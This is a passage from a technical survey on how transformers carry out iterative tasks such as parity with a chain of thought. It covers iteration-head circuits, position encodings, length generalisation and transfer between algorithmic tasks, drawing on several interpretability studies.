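For many rules, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. Parity, for example, needs only one. The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers every rule whose updates don't contain a structure as complicated as the rearrangements of five objects. This includes the polynomial rule, whose updates have the form a·s + b modulo 11. So none of the three tasks strictly requires a chain of thought. However, the guaranteed depth grows quickly with the number of states and may be impractical. Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary training produces shortcuts, but that these tend to fail on lengths the model didn't see in training.

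The limit is clearer for rules that have no known fixed-depth shortcut. He and colleagues used one such rule, multiplying elements from the group of 60 rearrangements. Even when trained to give the running product at every position, models without a chain tracked only about the first 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. That is well over one update per layer, but each model still failed beyond a certain length.

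Writing each state as a token removes this limit, because each run of the model then needs to perform only one update. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer can recognise any regular language (a pattern that a rule with finitely many states can check) if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length. Writing the states may also make learning easier. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), the upper bound on the error for learning parity grows exponentially with length if the model answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes the intermediate states. The actual errors may grow more slowly than these bounds.

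Writing every state also seems to matter. When He and colleagues trained models to write only every k-th product, accuracy stayed at chance, probably because having fewer written states to learn from made training harder. Limited depth can't explain the result for small k, since a four-layer model can track about 30 elements in one pass. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) tried the same thing with parity, for k from 1 to 4. Each written token then depends on the last written state and k new inputs, so a model that writes every state needs only two earlier tokens at each step. The number of earlier tokens needed affected how well the models handled longer inputs more than the length of the chain did.

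### One step of the circuit

Every training sequence consists of a token that identifies the task, the L inputs, an end-of-input marker, the L states and an end-of-sequence marker, in that order. If the first input is at position 1, the end-of-input marker is at position L + 1 and state sₜ is at position L + 1 + t.

The attention formula takes no account of word order, so the model needs another way to tell positions apart. Cabannes and colleagues gave it learned absolute positions, where the model learns one vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token there. With enough dimensions, token and position information can stay almost as separate in the stream as if they were stored side by side.

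Suppose the model is about to write sₜ. The last token so far is sₜ₋₁, at position L + t.

1. The stream at this position starts out with the vector for sₜ₋₁ plus the vector for position L + t.
2. The first-layer head attends to the end-of-input marker, which it recognises by its content, and brings back the vector for position L + 1.
3. The first MLP now has both positions available and works out which input comes next: (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1 = t.
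4. The second-layer head forms a query that matches the key of position t, attends there and brings back xₜ.
5. The second MLP combines xₜ with sₜ₋₁, which has been in the stream since step 1, and computes sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).
6. The model writes sₜ as its next token, and the process starts again one position further on.

At the first written step there is no earlier state, and the last token is the end-of-input marker, which the second MLP treats as s₀.

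The circuit needs two attention layers because the second head's query depends on t, which the model can compute only after the first head has located the marker. Steps 1 to 4 don't involve F, so the same two heads could serve any iterative task with this layout, provided the second MLP is large enough to learn the new rule.

The subtraction in step 3 is less like arithmetic than the formula suggests, because the model stores positions as learned vectors with no built-in order, not as numbers. For inputs of up to 32 tokens, there are 528 possible pairs of L and t, and the first MLP, together with the second head's query and key matrices, has to map each pair to the correct one of 32 positions. This is easy when the vectors have many dimensions. When they had few, Cabannes and colleagues found that the first head still located the marker but the second had trouble finding xₜ. In some small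 models, each input position also picked up a copy of the previous input in the first layer, so the second head had to tell apart only every other position.

### Parity on 1, 0, 1, 1

With four inputs, the end-of-input marker is at position 5. The table shows what happens at each step.

| Step t | Last token | First head attends to | Position worked out | Second head attends to | Update | State written |
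| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | end marker, position 5 | position 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | position 1, which holds 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 2 | s₁ = 1, position 6 | position 5 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | position 2, which holds 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 3 | s₂ = 1, position 7 | position 5 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | position 3, which holds 1 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| 4 | s₃ = 0, position 8 | position 5 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | position 4, which holds 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |

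The last state is 1, so the input contains an odd number of 1s. The first head attends to the same place every time, while the second moves one position to the right at each step. At position 9, the subtraction would give 5, so the second head would attend to the end marker, which could signal the model to write the end-of-sequence token.

An induction head couldn't do this job because it matches tokens by content, and the same few symbols keep recurring. At step 2 the last token is a 1, so an induction head would attend to whatever followed earlier 1s. The input has three 1s, followed respectively by a 0, a 1 and the end marker, so the head would retrieve a mixture of those three tokens.

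### What carries the computation forward

The table also shows that neither head has to fetch the old state. The old state is the last token in the text, so it enters the stream at the bottom of the next run and stays there until the second MLP uses it. The iteration head fetches the next input.

Changing the written s₂ in the example from 1 to 0 would leave both heads attending to the same positions, but the circuit would then write 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. Under parity, one wrong state makes all the later ones wrong, unless a second mistake cancels the first. Under the polynomial rule, an error lasts until the next input of 0. Under copying, an error has no effect on later states, because the rule ignores the old state.

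In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe an iteration head that attends to tokens the model has already written in order to carry interim results forward. Their example is a loop counter, in which the head attends to "Step 4" to write "Step 5". In the circuit that Cabannes and colleagues describe, the first head instead attends to the end-of-input marker and the second to the inputs. A loop counter is also an odd example, because the next number depends only on the last one and there is no new input to fetch. The survey's broader point, that a model can use its own text as external memory, fits Cabannes and colleagues' account.

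In ordinary text, a model might need both kinds of head. A state such as "12 apples left, 3 baskets full" takes up several tokens, so the last token doesn't hold all of it. Cabannes and colleagues speculate that early layers of a large model could condense an input sentence into something like xₜ and the written reasoning into something like sₜ₋₁, and that later layers could turn the new state back into words. Some head would then have to gather the state from earlier written tokens, as in the survey's description. Their experiments didn't test this conjecture. The distinction matters when searching a pretrained model for iteration heads, because heads that attend to the last written step have very different attention patterns from heads that attend to the next unused input.

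### Evidence that trained models use the circuit

Cabannes and colleagues worked out the circuit in theory, then checked whether training produces it. Their main models had two layers, with one attention head per layer, and were trained on inputs of 1 to 32 tokens.

The attention patterns match the design. In a model trained on parity, with 29 inputs, the first head attended to the end-of-input marker at position 30 throughout the chain, while the second head moved along the inputs one at a time. For a given length, the patterns hardly varied with the input values, as expected from the circuit, since the two heads' targets depend only on positions.

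The first head shows why attention patterns alone are weak evidence of what a head does. It supplies a position that the second head needs in order to attend to the right place. But because it attends to one special token at every step, it looks just like a head that uses an attention sink to do nothing.

The researchers therefore changed the attention weights directly. Unlike activation patching, this edits where a head reads from.

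| Change to the attention weights | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only the ideal pattern in both heads and set all other weights to zero | stays perfect |
| Remove the first head's attention to the end-of-input marker | falls to near random |
| Remove the second head's attention to position t | falls to near random |

The first result shows that the model needs no attention routes other than these two, and the other results show that it needs both. The second test is less specific than it may seem, because when a head puts almost all its attention on one token, removing that attention is nearly the same as removing the head. The case therefore depends on combining it with the first result, which shows that these two routes are enough.

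The near-random scores also make sense for parity. Without xₜ, the model can't predict the new state from the old one, because the next input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without the marker's position, it can't tell which input comes next. At position 8, for instance, it should write the fourth state if there are four inputs but the second if there are six.

To test whether the attention circuit is separate from the update rule, Cabannes and colleagues took a model trained only on copying and retrained its second MLP on parity, keeping everything else frozen. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the parity data.

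This is strong evidence that the copying model's heads already fetched the right input, because an MLP can't read xₜ from elsewhere in the text, however much it is retrained. The old state was also available, although copying doesn't use it, because the residual stream always contains the last token. The new MLP only had to start using it.

The parts of the circuit don't always have such separate roles. In other settings, Cabannes and colleagues found that several parts computed F together: the second MLP, the second head's value and output matrices, and the final matrix that turns the stream into token scores. In a model with three layers and two heads per layer, they recognised a similar pattern, but it was spread across several heads in different layers. Removing one head at a time from such a model could easily underestimate the circuit's importance, for the same reason that this method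 misses backup heads.

The patching results apply to models that had learned this circuit, but a model can also write correct states without it. For parity, a one-layer model learned to write a correct chain, although an iteration head needs two layers.

### How the circuit depends on position encoding

The circuit relies on each input and each state being a single token, the inputs coming in the order the rule uses them, and a unique marker showing where they end. It also relies on absolute positions, which limits the lengths it can handle. A model trained on at most 32 inputs has never learned where the second head should attend on step 33.

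Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) found in *Your Context Is Not an Array* that locating the next input is the difficult part of the task. They used nearly the same format for parity: the bits, an end marker and the running parity. They fine-tuned small pretrained models on inputs of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on up to 60. One model used learned absolute positions, and the others used two kinds of relative position. Writing out the states helped very little beyond the trained lengths. On a 40-bit input, a model found the right bit for the first 20 steps and then lost track of its position in the input.

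The models handled the longer inputs perfectly once Ebrahimi and colleagues put each bit directly before its state, in the order x₁, s₁, x₂, s₂ and so on. The next bit is then always the last token and the old state is the one before it, so the model doesn't need an iteration head. Putting matching random words before each bit and its state also worked, since the model could then find the bit by its matching word. Models trained from scratch didn't benefit from these words, which suggests that the other models had learned to use them during pretraining on ordinary text.

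Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, kept the original order and changed the position labels. They gave the k-th input and the k-th state the same label:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | = | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | = | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Label | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

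When the model is about to write s₁, the last token has label 1 and the input it needs has label 2. For s₂, the labels are 2 and 3. The next input's label is always one higher than the last token's, however many inputs there are, so the model no longer has to locate the end marker and subtract. With these labels and written states, accuracy was near-perfect on up to 100 bits. Models that wrote the states but used either no position encoding or one called FIRE did well only up to about 35 bits. The choice of position encoding therefore still matters with a chain of thought, as *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) also concluded.

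#### With relative positions

Most current language models use rotary position encoding instead of learned absolute positions, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026). Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. As a result, the match between two tokens depends on their content and the distance between them, but not on where they are in the text.

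The layout of the prompt shows how this would change the problem. (This is a derivation, not a finding of Cabannes and colleagues.) When the model is about to write sₜ, the last token is at position L + t and the input it needs is at position t, so the distance back is

(L + t) − t = L

This distance is the same at every step. In the parity example, the second head attends from position 5 to 1, from 6 to 2, from 7 to 3 and from 8 to 4, always four positions back. Within one prompt, a head that attends a fixed distance back would be enough, and the model wouldn't need to work out t.

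But the input length L changes from prompt to prompt, and a head that always reads four positions back works for four inputs but fails for six. The model would have to compute L and use it to set the distance. It might do this at the end-of-input marker, using the marker's distance from the start of the text, and every later position could then read L from there. The first head would work much as before, but it would retrieve a length instead of a position.

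Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, studied a closely related operation. In their task, the model must read a number in the text, go back that many positions, and copy the letter there. They proved that a single rotary head can do this for inputs up to any chosen maximum length. In their construction, all the keys point in the same direction and each number has its own query direction, so the rotation aligns the query and key only at the right distance. They found a similar arrangement in a model they trained.

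In this construction, precision falls quickly as the text gets longer. The gap between the score of the right token and the next best is at most

2π² ÷ n²

for an input of n tokens, so doubling the length cuts this limit to a quarter. It is about 0.019 for 32 tokens and 0.002 for 100. With such small gaps, the softmax spreads attention over neighbouring tokens as well as the right one.

Urrutia and colleagues compared this number task, in which the model counts positions, with a letter task, in which it follows matching letters. A model trained on the letter task stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs 53 times as long as those in training, while a model trained on the number task barely worked on longer inputs. The researchers also gave one-step versions of both tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning turned off. With 32 tokens, every model scored below 50% on the number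 task and above 88% on the letter task. With 100 tokens, the scores were below 10% and above 65%, respectively.

These models had to find a position from a written number in a single pass, which differs slightly from what an iteration head does. Still, the results suggest that a pretrained model would have trouble counting back L positions through a long prompt to fetch the next input. It would probably do better if the text contained something to match, such as a numbered list of inputs or a reasoning chain that repeats each input before using it.

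## What makes iteration heads form, and how they help with new tasks

A two-layer transformer can learn an iteration head, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will. Cabannes and colleagues varied the task, the model's width and the input length to see when iteration heads form, then tested whether a model that already has one learns a new task faster.

### The training runs and the peakiness score

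Their standard model had two layers with one head each and a width of 128, so the stream held 128 numbers at each position. They trained it for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on random inputs of 1 to 32 tokens. They report using 1,024 sequences per length, but their stated total of 16,384 would fit 512 per length. The models learned short inputs first, and accuracy on longer ones then rose in steps.

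To check for the circuit in many models at once, they defined a peakiness score for each head:

peakiness = written steps at which the head gives its expected target more than half its attention ÷ all written steps

The first head's target is the end-of-input marker, and the second's is the next input, xₜ. If the second head gives xₜ weights of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.45 over four steps, it scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

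The peakiness score treats a weight of 0.51 the same as 1, and a weight of 0.49 the same as 0. Two heads that each gave xₜ 40% of their attention would both score zero, even if together they supplied all the information the model needed. Like the retrieval score, peakiness shows only where a head attends.

### Width, length and depth

On the polynomial rule, Cabannes and colleagues compared two-layer models with a chain of thought, two-layer models that answered directly, and one-layer models with a chain of thought, across a grid of widths and maximum input lengths. The two-layer models with a chain of thought clearly did best, as expected from the circuit.

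Narrower two-layer models with a chain were less accurate. The first head almost always learned to find the marker, except when all the inputs were very short and the model could perhaps use a different method for each length. The second head varied much more, since narrow models struggle to subtract positions.

Some narrow models got round this with the variant mentioned earlier, in which the first head copies each input into the next position and the second head attends only to every second input. With four inputs, the second head works like this:

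| Step | Input needed | Second head attends to | Inputs stored there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x₁ | position 2 | x₁, x₂ |
| 2 | x₂ | position 2 | x₁, x₂ |
| 3 | x₃ | position 4 | x₃, x₄ |
| 4 | x₄ | position 4 | x₃, x₄ |

Later parts of the model must then pick the right input from each pair. Although the model still gets the right input at every step, the second head would have a peakiness of only 0.5, because it attends to position t at steps 2 and 4 but not at steps 1 and 3.

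When Cabannes and colleagues made the position vectors very small, models trained on parity stopped forming an iteration head. The researchers had expected small vectors to push the model towards a tidy structure that makes subtraction easy.

The peakiness measurements come from only one model for each combination of width and length, and neighbouring combinations sometimes gave quite different results. The broad trend with width is therefore more reliable than any single measurement.

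### Parity has several solutions

Cabannes and colleagues repeated the comparison on parity, with 5,000 epochs of training, and got a less clear result. For inputs of up to about 10 bits, they split all possible strings evenly between training and testing. Models of width 32 did better answering directly than using a chain of thought on inputs of up to 32 bits. Adding up 32 bits is apparently easier for a narrow model than subtracting positions. On long inputs, wider models that answered directly tended to memorise the training data, while those that used a chain of thought did better on new inputs. The researchers call this last observation anecdotal.

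The researchers' one-layer model wrote correct parity chains without an iteration head, and they didn't work out how. Two-layer models were less likely to form the circuit when trained on parity than when trained on the polynomial rule. So a correct chain of thought is weak evidence that a model has an iteration head, especially on a task as simple as parity.

### From the polynomial rule to parity

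For the transfer experiment, Cabannes and colleagues used inputs of up to 16 tokens, with 512 sequences per length. They trained models on the polynomial rule for 200 epochs, when the second head had a high peakiness score. They then switched the data to parity and kept training the whole model.

The models solved parity in fewer than 30 further epochs, for a total of under 300, while models trained only on parity needed about 1,000. These figures come from accuracy curves averaged over 100 runs. The average approaches 100% only once the slowest runs have finished, so a typical run on parity alone may need fewer than 1,000 epochs.

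The researchers reset the optimiser's running averages of past gradients at the switch, so the benefit must come from the model's weights. The second head's peakiness stayed high during parity training, which suggests that the model kept the circuit and learned a new update rule for it. The earlier experiment with a copying model supports this, because retraining one MLP was enough even with the heads frozen.

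But the polynomial models had also learned other useful things, such as the layout of the sequences, the meaning of the end marker and the need to write one state per input. One possible control is to train a model on a task with the same layout whose answers don't depend on the inputs, then switch it to parity. If that model also learned parity quickly, the iteration head would explain less of the speedup.

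### Why the polynomial rule is easier to learn

Arithmetic modulo 11 is a good preparation for adding bits. Cabannes and colleagues chose the polynomial rule because the order of the inputs affects the result. The table shows the rule applied to the same three numbers in two orders.

| Inputs | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 5, 2 | 0 × 3 + 1 = 1 | 1 × 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 × 2 + 1 = 13, which becomes 2 |
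| 2, 5, 3 | 0 × 2 + 1 = 1 | 1 × 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 × 3 + 1 = 19, which becomes 8 |

A model that knows which numbers occurred but not their order can't get both answers right, though it can for parity, because 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1 both have a final parity of 0. Their intermediate states differ (1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0), so a chain of thought still requires some information about order. But at step t, the model could either add xₜ to the last state or recount the 1s among the first t inputs. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that such alternatives pull the weights in different directions during training and slow it down. As evidence, they note that peakiness varied a lot between runs on parity.

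The two rules also differ in how much a model gains by learning only half the circuit. (This is a calculation from the rules that the researchers did not test.) Under the polynomial rule, the first state is always 1 and any later input of 0 resets the state to 1, so a model that finds xₜ but ignores the old state will make better predictions. Under parity, finding xₜ alone helps only at the first step. After that, the new state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given only xₜ, so the model also needs the old state. Training on parity may therefore do little to make the second head find xₜ.

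Multiplying rearrangements of five objects, a task that He and colleagues used, could help distinguish between the two explanations. Order matters in this task, but after the first step the next input alone gives no information about the new state. If a small model learned the task quickly, that would support the explanation based on order, although the task would also be harder for other reasons, including its 60 states.

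### What theory says about learning from written steps

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that written steps can make a hard task learnable. The task is to find the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits, so the model must also learn which bits matter. When the hidden subset is large and the model is trained only on final answers, no gradient-based method can reliably learn the task in a reasonable number of training steps if the gradients contain tiny worst-case errors.

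They then gave a one-layer transformer the correct intermediate results during training. It multiplies the hidden bits in pairs, then multiplies the results, and so on. If the bits are −1 and 1, the average of two bits a and b is 0 when they differ and −1 or 1 when they match. A function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(−1) = φ(1) = 1 therefore gives

φ((a + b) ÷ 2) = a × b

Attention only has to average the right two positions. The model can learn where they are in a single update of its weights, because each written step shows which pair to combine. But Kim and Suzuki built φ into the model, so the model didn't have to learn the update rule. The negative result also doesn't apply to the parity task of Cabannes and colleagues, where the answer depends on every bit and some models learned to answer directly.

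#### Fetching and updating as separate skills

Huang, Wen and colleagues proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) that a model can learn both parts. Their problems name each state, as in "x₁ = g₁(x₀), x₂ = g₂(x₁)", where each g is an action that changes the state. They first train the MLP on one-step problems, where it learns to apply an action. They then freeze the MLP and train the attention on two-step problems, where the attention learns to find the right action and the latest state.

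This supports the idea that attention can fetch information while an MLP updates the state. But the researchers imposed the two training stages, and the models with iteration heads learned everything at once. The model in the proof also has no residual stream, so its attention must fetch the old state as well as the next action.

Huang and colleagues' model finds an action by the name of the state rather than by its position. When they shuffled the instructions, its attention followed the names. A one-layer model trained on chains of 5 steps stayed almost perfectly accurate on chains of 160 steps when the actions were rotations of a six-position cycle. This fits the evidence that iteration heads fail on longer inputs because they locate the next input by position.

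When the actions were arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, the same kind of model failed much sooner. Huang and colleagues attribute this to distractors, which are other instructions that happen to produce the right next state. A model can attend to these during training without making a mistake, so its attention stays less focused. But distractors can't be the whole explanation, because a random instruction is nearly as likely to be a distractor with the rotations (1 in 6) as with the rearrangements (1 in 5). The model also had to learn 120 rearrangements instead of six rotations.

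Further training largely solved the problem. The researchers had the model write solutions to 10-step problems, trained it on those solutions, and repeated this with 20-step and 40-step problems. It then matched the rotation model on problems of up to 160 steps.

#### When a model learns the wrong rule

A model trained on a few written steps can learn a rule that works for many more. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) shows this for gradient descent, which improves an estimate by repeating the same calculation. The paper does not establish whether training on written steps also teaches a model to combine different kinds of steps.

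Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, calculated how many steps are enough. Their simplified attention model sees M training problems, each with K steps of gradient descent on D unknown numbers. It has to learn a D × D matrix that describes how to use the current estimate. The first step starts from zero and reveals nothing about this matrix, but each of the other K − 1 steps gives D equations. If each problem comes with more than D worked examples, the model learns the exact rule when

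M × (K − 1) × D > D², or M × (K − 1) > D

For D = 100, the model needs more than 100 problems with two steps each, or more than 10 problems with 11 steps each. With fewer worked examples per problem, it needs more written steps. Above the threshold, it can correctly produce chains longer than any it saw in training.

Below the threshold, the error can grow in two ways. Suppose z is one part of the estimate and c is a fixed input:

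zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + c (errors accumulate)

zₜ₊₁ = r × zₜ + c, with r above 1 (errors multiply)

After 20 steps from zero with c = 1, the first gives 20 and the second, with r = 1.1, gives about 57. When each problem has few worked examples, more training steps can at first make long chains worse, because the model learns to use its old estimate before it learns to use it correctly. Takanami and Pehlevan saw the same pattern in a small model with ordinary softmax attention.

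Errors can't grow like this under parity, where a state is either right or wrong. The more applicable result is that a model can predict individual training steps well yet still have learned a rule that fails over a long chain.

#### Tasks that written steps don't rescue

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on facts about made-up entities and on questions that combine those facts. They then tested the models on similar questions about entities that had appeared in the facts but not in the training questions.

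| Task | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy answering directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three | 92% | 18% |
| Follow two relations in turn | 100% | 0% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

Following relations is an iterative task. The state is the current entity (say, Alice), the next input is a relation ("works at"), and the update looks up the stored fact. The last task requires searching through many candidates, and the model failed at it even though it wrote 93% of the intermediate steps correctly. Written steps help only if each run of the model has a manageable amount of work left to do.

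### Do code and maths build the same circuits?

Cabannes and colleagues infer that adding code or maths to a large model's training data might create reusable reasoning circuits, much as training on the polynomial rule did for parity. Their experiment shows that a tiny model can learn one iterative task faster after training on another. But the two tasks had identical layouts, and the model was trained on nothing else. Real code is far more varied, and a model trained on it could learn to predict the next token in many other ways.

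Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test at larger scale in *Procedural Pretraining*. They trained models first on the output of simple algorithms, then on other tasks. In some experiments, they kept only the attention layers or only the MLPs from the first stage and reset the rest. The table shows accuracy for small two-layer models. "Removing duplicates" means removing repeated tokens from a list, and the cellular automaton is a fixed rule that updates a row of bits.

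| First stage, and layers kept | Finding a value by its key | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Removing duplicates, all layers | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Removing duplicates, attention only | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Cellular automaton, all layers | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Cellular automaton, MLPs only | 8.7% | 63.1% | 70.5% | 77.1% |

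Attention layers trained on one task can help a model learn another, while keeping the MLPs from the first task can hurt. The contrast was just as large after training on copying, one of the tasks that produces iteration heads. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), models that kept all their layers from copying found the right value 18.8% of the time, while models that kept only the attention layers found it 99.0% of the time. Outside language, *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) also found that attention layers accounted for much of the benefit in predicting the properties of molecules, though one type of training data required both kinds of layer.

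Jiang and colleagues did not reproduce these gains by only making attention more focused, so it matters what the heads attend to. This is another reason not to treat focused attention as useful in itself.

Reversed addition most resembles an iterative task, because the model works from the lowest digit up and carries a digit forward. On this task, keeping the attention layers trained on the duplicates task made the model worse than having no first stage. Training first on the cellular automaton helped, but only when the model kept all its layers. Earlier training on one procedure can therefore interfere with another, and the useful part isn't always in the attention layers.

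The benefits did extend to more realistic data. After a first stage of about two million tokens, a model reached the same loss on English web text with 55% of the usual data, and on code with 67%. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters still showed gains. Keeping only the attention layers worked best for pure code, while keeping only the MLPs worked best for English. This fits poorly with the idea that training on code improves reasoning in plain English through the attention circuits it forms, although Jiang and colleagues studied transfer from abstract data to code, not from code to English.

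Studies of code in pretraining data have mixed results. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and found that language tasks benefited most when code made up 15–25% of the data. In models with one billion parameters, *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that a larger share of code correlated with better scores on a test of social reasoning (0.51) and, more strongly, with worse scores on HellaSwag (−0.94). Most of these tests require only a short answer, so they are unlikely to reveal a circuit that helps a model write long chains of reasoning.

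None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve training two models that differ only in how much code is in their training data, looking for heads that fetch the next unused input during written reasoning, and removing those heads.

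## Other ways a model keeps a running state

In the iteration-head circuit, attention heads fetch the next input and an MLP computes the new state, so either could reasonably be described as tracking the state. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, attributed state tracking to the MLPs and found that single heads had little effect.

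### A circuit made mostly of MLPs

They trained transformers with the design of GPT-2 small on group word problems, in which the model multiplies a sequence of group elements. The main group was the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, a rule with no known fixed-depth shortcut. The model reads all the inputs m, then a delimiter, and then writes the running product q after each input:

m₁ m₂ … mₙ : q₁ q₂ … qₙ

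To find the circuit, the researchers used activation patching on one MLP or head at a time, with a second prompt that has a different answer. At step i, the first MLP mattered at the position of the next input, mᵢ, and the last few MLPs mattered at the position of the last written state. The first MLP turns the input into a form that later layers can use, and the late MLPs compute the new state. The final MLP contributed 72% of the rise in the right answer's logit.

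The neurons in these MLPs behave a little like a lookup table. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of an old state and an input, and 60 of those pairs lead to any given new state. Many neurons respond mainly to pairs that lead to one particular state. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in the final MLP to a state, 80% in the MLP before it and 39% in the one before that. They counted a neuron as a match if at least 12 of the 60 pairs that activated it most strongly led to the same state. That standard is loose, although chance would give only one on average. For about 15% of the final MLP's neurons, all 60 pairs led to the same state.

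### What the heads contribute

All the inputs come before all the states, as they do in the experiments of Cabannes and colleagues. Only attention heads can carry mᵢ from there to the last position, so if the first MLP matters at the position of mᵢ, some heads must matter too. The layout could explain the weak head effects if each input came directly before its state, because the heads would then have little to move, but it can't explain them here.

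Zhang and colleagues did find heads that move information from the next input, mᵢ, to the last written state at every step. On longer sequences, the model also gathers information about the inputs at the delimiter and reads it from there. To test the direct route, they stopped the last position from attending to mᵢ. They then used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. In the middle and later layers, the probe could identify mᵢ at the last position more than 90% of the time before the change and almost never afterwards.

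Several heads probably carry the same input, so replacing one leaves the others to do the job. The scoring formula also makes moderate effects look tiny. It is

½ × [(P\*(q′) − P(q′)) ÷ P(q′) + (P(q) − P\*(q)) ÷ P\*(q)]

where q is the right answer, q′ is the other prompt's answer, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. Suppose the model gives q a probability of 0.99 and q′ a probability of 0.0001. A patch that swaps the two probabilities scores about 9,900. A patch that lowers q to 0.60 and raises q′ to 0.01 scores only about 50, and would be invisible on a chart scaled to fit the first result.

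The patching results therefore don't contradict the iteration head, which also leaves the update to an MLP.

In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on prompts that put each action next to the states before and after it, using phrases like "take action M, go to state b". Using patching, they found that information about the last action didn't reliably reach the final token, and they concluded that several heads were mostly matching patterns. But these models had to infer the rule from the prompt, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the layout. The parity experiments of Ebrahimi and colleagues are a cleaner comparison because they changed only the layout.

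### Skipped and false steps

Real chains of thought often leave steps out. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by randomly deleting intermediate states from the training data. A probe at the last position could then find the next three states, with later states becoming readable in later layers. When the researchers suppressed the next state, the one after it disappeared as well. The model apparently did up to three successive updates in a single run, using a few layers for each.

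This result is better than that of He and colleagues, who trained models to write only every k-th product and found that accuracy stayed at chance. Random deletion leaves many single steps in the training data, and the model may need these to learn the rule.

The researchers also put false states into the chain. A mistake before the last state made almost no difference, because the model uses only the last state and the next input. A mistake in the last state reduced accuracy to 1.7%. We should expect this from a model that follows the rule faithfully, since in a group a wrong old state always leads to a wrong new one.

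Training on chains with false last states raised this accuracy to 89.6%. The retrained model seems to ignore the false token and recover the true state from the position before it, where it had already computed that state to predict the next token. When the researchers blocked attention to that earlier position in the final layer, a probe could no longer find the right new state. Blocking it in a model without this training changed little.

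So a transformer can pass a state from one position to the next without relying on the written token, but only a limited number of times, because each transfer uses up some of the model's depth.

### Counting with written steps

Counting is also an iterative task, in which the state is the number of items so far and each new item adds one. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied counting in pretrained models. They scattered between one and 20 one-sentence records, each giving a city and its score, through a long passage of essays and asked the models how many records there were. They compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning in 12 models or pairs of related models.

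Reasoning helped in every case, by 28 to 63 percentage points on average over passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest passages fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with 20.

#### Broad and targeted heads

The researchers examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. When a model answers directly, some heads spread their attention over all the records just before it writes the number. When it reasons, it usually lists the records, and some heads attend to the next one just before the model writes it down. Two scores describe these patterns:

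broad score = M × exp(H) ÷ N

targeted score = attention to the next record

N is the number of records, M is the head's total attention to them, and exp(H) is the effective number of records it spreads that attention over, where H is the entropy of the head's attention over the records. For four records, with record 2 next, two invented heads would score as follows.

| Attention to records 1–4 | Broad score | Targeted score |
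| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 × 4 ÷ 4 = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.2 | 0.8 |

Shan and colleagues then removed the heads with high targeted scores while the models were listing records. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rate rose and, in brackets, how much it rose when they removed random heads in the same layers.

| Model | Heads removed | Misses the next record | Gets the final count wrong |
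| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 128 of 1,152 | +60 (+10) | +100 (+37) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6 of 56 | +80 (+7) | +100 (+57) |

(The 56 are Gemma's global-attention heads, which can read the whole text.)

These numbers come from only ten prompts per model. The heads also stayed off for the rest of the answer, so some of the wrong counts may come from other damage. Removing even random heads spoiled more than half of Gemma's counts. The effect on the next record is better evidence that these heads do the fetching.

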